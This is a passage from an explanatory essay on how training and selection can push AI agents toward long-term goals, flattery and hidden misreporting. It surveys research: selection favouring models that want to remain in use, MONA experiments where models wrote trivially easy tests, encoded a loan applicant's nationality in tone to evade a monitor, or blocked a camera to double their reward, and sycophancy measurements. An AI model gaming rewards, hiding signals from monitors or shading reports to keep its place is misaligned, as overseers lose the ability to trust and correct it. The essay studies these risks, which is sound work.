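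The researchers also trained many of the basic learners in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Agents that had been cooperating tended to enter the final step of an interval in a better position, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though every learner still had a discount factor of 0. Shorter intervals made this more common because the outer loop ran more often.

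A longer view was only part of the explanation, since the effect also appeared when the outer loop covered a single step. This happened because an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and is receiving the benefit. The same correlation can mislead Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action. Its data mostly contain cooperation after cooperation and cheating after cheating, so it can rate cooperation as highly as cheating. In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

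Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender that gained accuracy if its users became easier to predict. With the outer loop added, its predictions improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly restored short-sighted behaviour in the simple tests but did not work for the recommender.

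The result shows that setting a short horizon in the training algorithm isn't enough if some other process selects for later effects, but these learners were tiny, and it doesn't show how often large language models acquire long-term goals. A company runs such a process when it tries eight versions of an agent with customers for a month and keeps the most popular. The trial favours agents whose reports prove accurate if founders learn within the month which reports were wrong, and otherwise favours agents that please them.

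Carlsmith expects outer loops in which developers choose among models to exert much weaker pressure than training itself. Choosing one model out of eight provides at most three bits of information, whereas training can use the scores of thousands of attempts. But developers can repeat the choice with every new version, and the models they keep may become the starting point for the next ones.

*The behavioral selection model* therefore predicts that selection will favour goals that correlate with being chosen, including wanting developers to speak well of the model. Redwood Research describes one model that wants above all to remain in use, even if this means giving up reward now, and another that wants everything to look good to its developer, so that the developer never sees a reason to fix it. Both would care more about their reputation with developers, who decide what happens to them,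 than about a particular user's opinion.

Carlsmith and others describe an "honest test" that might reveal such a model. Developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something they would plainly dislike. A model that wants only the reward for the current task should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards. One that wants to stay in use should refuse, because accepting would damage its reputation. But an honest model would refuse too, and so might a short-sighted one that doesn't believe the offer.

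### Judging each step in advance

If later rewards teach an agent to set up flattering results, developers could stop those rewards from reaching earlier steps. This is the purpose of MONA, the Google DeepMind method that relies on an overseer's foresight. An ordinary agent learns to maximize the discounted sum of its present and later rewards. With MONA, it learns to maximize only

r<sub>t</sub> + A<sub>t</sub>

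where r<sub>t</sub> is the immediate reward and A<sub>t</sub> is the overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the founder's case, the overseer would judge the list of interviewees before anybody had spoken to them. A list of friends would probably get a low mark, and the enthusiastic report that it later produced could not make up for it.

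Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks in which an early step could corrupt a later reward. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. An evaluator checked whether the tests were valid, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

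Another task more closely resembles a misleading report. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as it could have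 without knowing the nationality.

In a third task, a simple agent had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice, but the agent trained with MONA did not. Less accurate forecasts from the overseer made the task harder to learn, though with some planning horizons the agent still did well without cheating.

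The protection depends on where the forecasts come from. When the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion in the loan task with the results that a fixed copy of the model obtained from each summary, the hidden signals returned, because the earlier step was again rewarded for real outcomes. Methods that wait to see how advice turns out have the same problem: they can expose a flattering reply that an immediate rating would reward, but they also reward an agent for arranging the evidence on which the later rating depends.

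MONA has the opposite weakness. It removes the incentive to prepare a flattering report hours in advance, but not the incentive to flatter in the report itself or to persuade the overseer that a bad step is promising. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that MONA would prevent agents from learning brilliant strategies that no overseer could recognize in advance, and they don't recommend it for current systems. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, so they don't show how well an overseer could judge each of the 300 steps in a day's work.

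### Habits copied from people

A model already has social habits when its training on long tasks begins. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward because they learned to imitate people who have it. He expects agents built by reinforcement learning alone to lack it. An agent that imitates people might therefore confess a mistake because a conscientious employee would, even if doing so earned no reward.

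More reinforcement learning might wear such habits away. Byrnes reports that pessimists consider them fake, brittle or unstable, and expect them to break down as models become more powerful. He takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI. *The behavioral selection model* also predicts that imitation will matter less as developers train models harder on rewards, but notes that it still strongly influences current models. Many of them finish training without cheating in ways that would have earned more reward, because they never tried those cheats and so training couldn't reinforce them.

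Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that models learn from human text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, training on long tasks might turn the assistant into a different kind of character rather than simply remove its human habits. Rewards for polished reports could favour a character who hides problems from clients, while rewards for accurate reports could favour a careful auditor. Either character might also have habits that training never rewarded, including concern for a professional reputation.

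If the human habits did fade, the model would not necessarily become a calculating adviser. It could lose the discomfort of lying without learning to plan for lasting esteem, and still care only about its score on today's task. It would then resemble the short-sighted adviser, except that its task would last all day instead of one meeting.

### What newer models show

The available results don't show newer models flattering more, as might be expected if long tasks made models more sycophantic. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes its pre-release tests, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic adds a reservation about "wet blanket" responses and says that Sonnet 5 is still less well aligned overall than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in long projects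 but no new concerning alignment properties.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of long tasks, because developers have also trained directly against sycophancy. OpenAI, for example, scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. A newer model may flatter less because this training outweighed a harmful effect of long tasks, or because long tasks had no harmful effect. To tell which, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on short tasks and another on long tasks, with the same graders and the same training against sycophancy.

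A lower score may also mean that a model flatters in ways the test doesn't detect. *Fixed or just hidden?* argues that a penalty can create this hidden flattery as well as favour it, because training moves a model toward whatever earns more reward. The loan experiment is a small example of hidden signals that a monitor missed. *The behavioral selection model* adds that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes their evaluations may teach it to behave well only in evaluations, and suggests that this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

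Real conversations are harder for a model to recognize as tests. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. No program can check the answers on these subjects, so the higher rates fit the idea that flattery persists where only a reader can judge. However, people may also ask for reassurance more often on these subjects.

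None of these figures measures how agents describe their own finished work. The experiment by Williams and colleagues comes closer, because their small model learned from user ratings to say that a failed booking had gone through, but its conversations lasted only a turn or two. A direct test would give an agent a long task with a fault that it is likely to notice, then compare its report with the log of what it did. Researchers would count omissions as well as false statements, since a report can mislead even if everything in it is true.

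Such a test could also measure how far ahead the agent cares about its reputation. In one version, the founder would check the work before the agent receives its score. In another, the founder would check it a month after the score is final and then decide whether to keep using the agent. An agent that cares only about the score should admit the fault in the first version and hide it in the second. An agent that wants lasting esteem should admit it in both, as an honest agent would. To tell those two apart, the researchers would need a third version in which nobody ever checks.

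The test would be harder to interpret for an agent in ordinary use, which usually receives no score. Redwood Research suggests that a model that wants reward may still behave as if it were in training, because it can't rule out that it is. Anyone running the test would therefore have to say in the prompt when the score becomes final, and check that the agent believed this.
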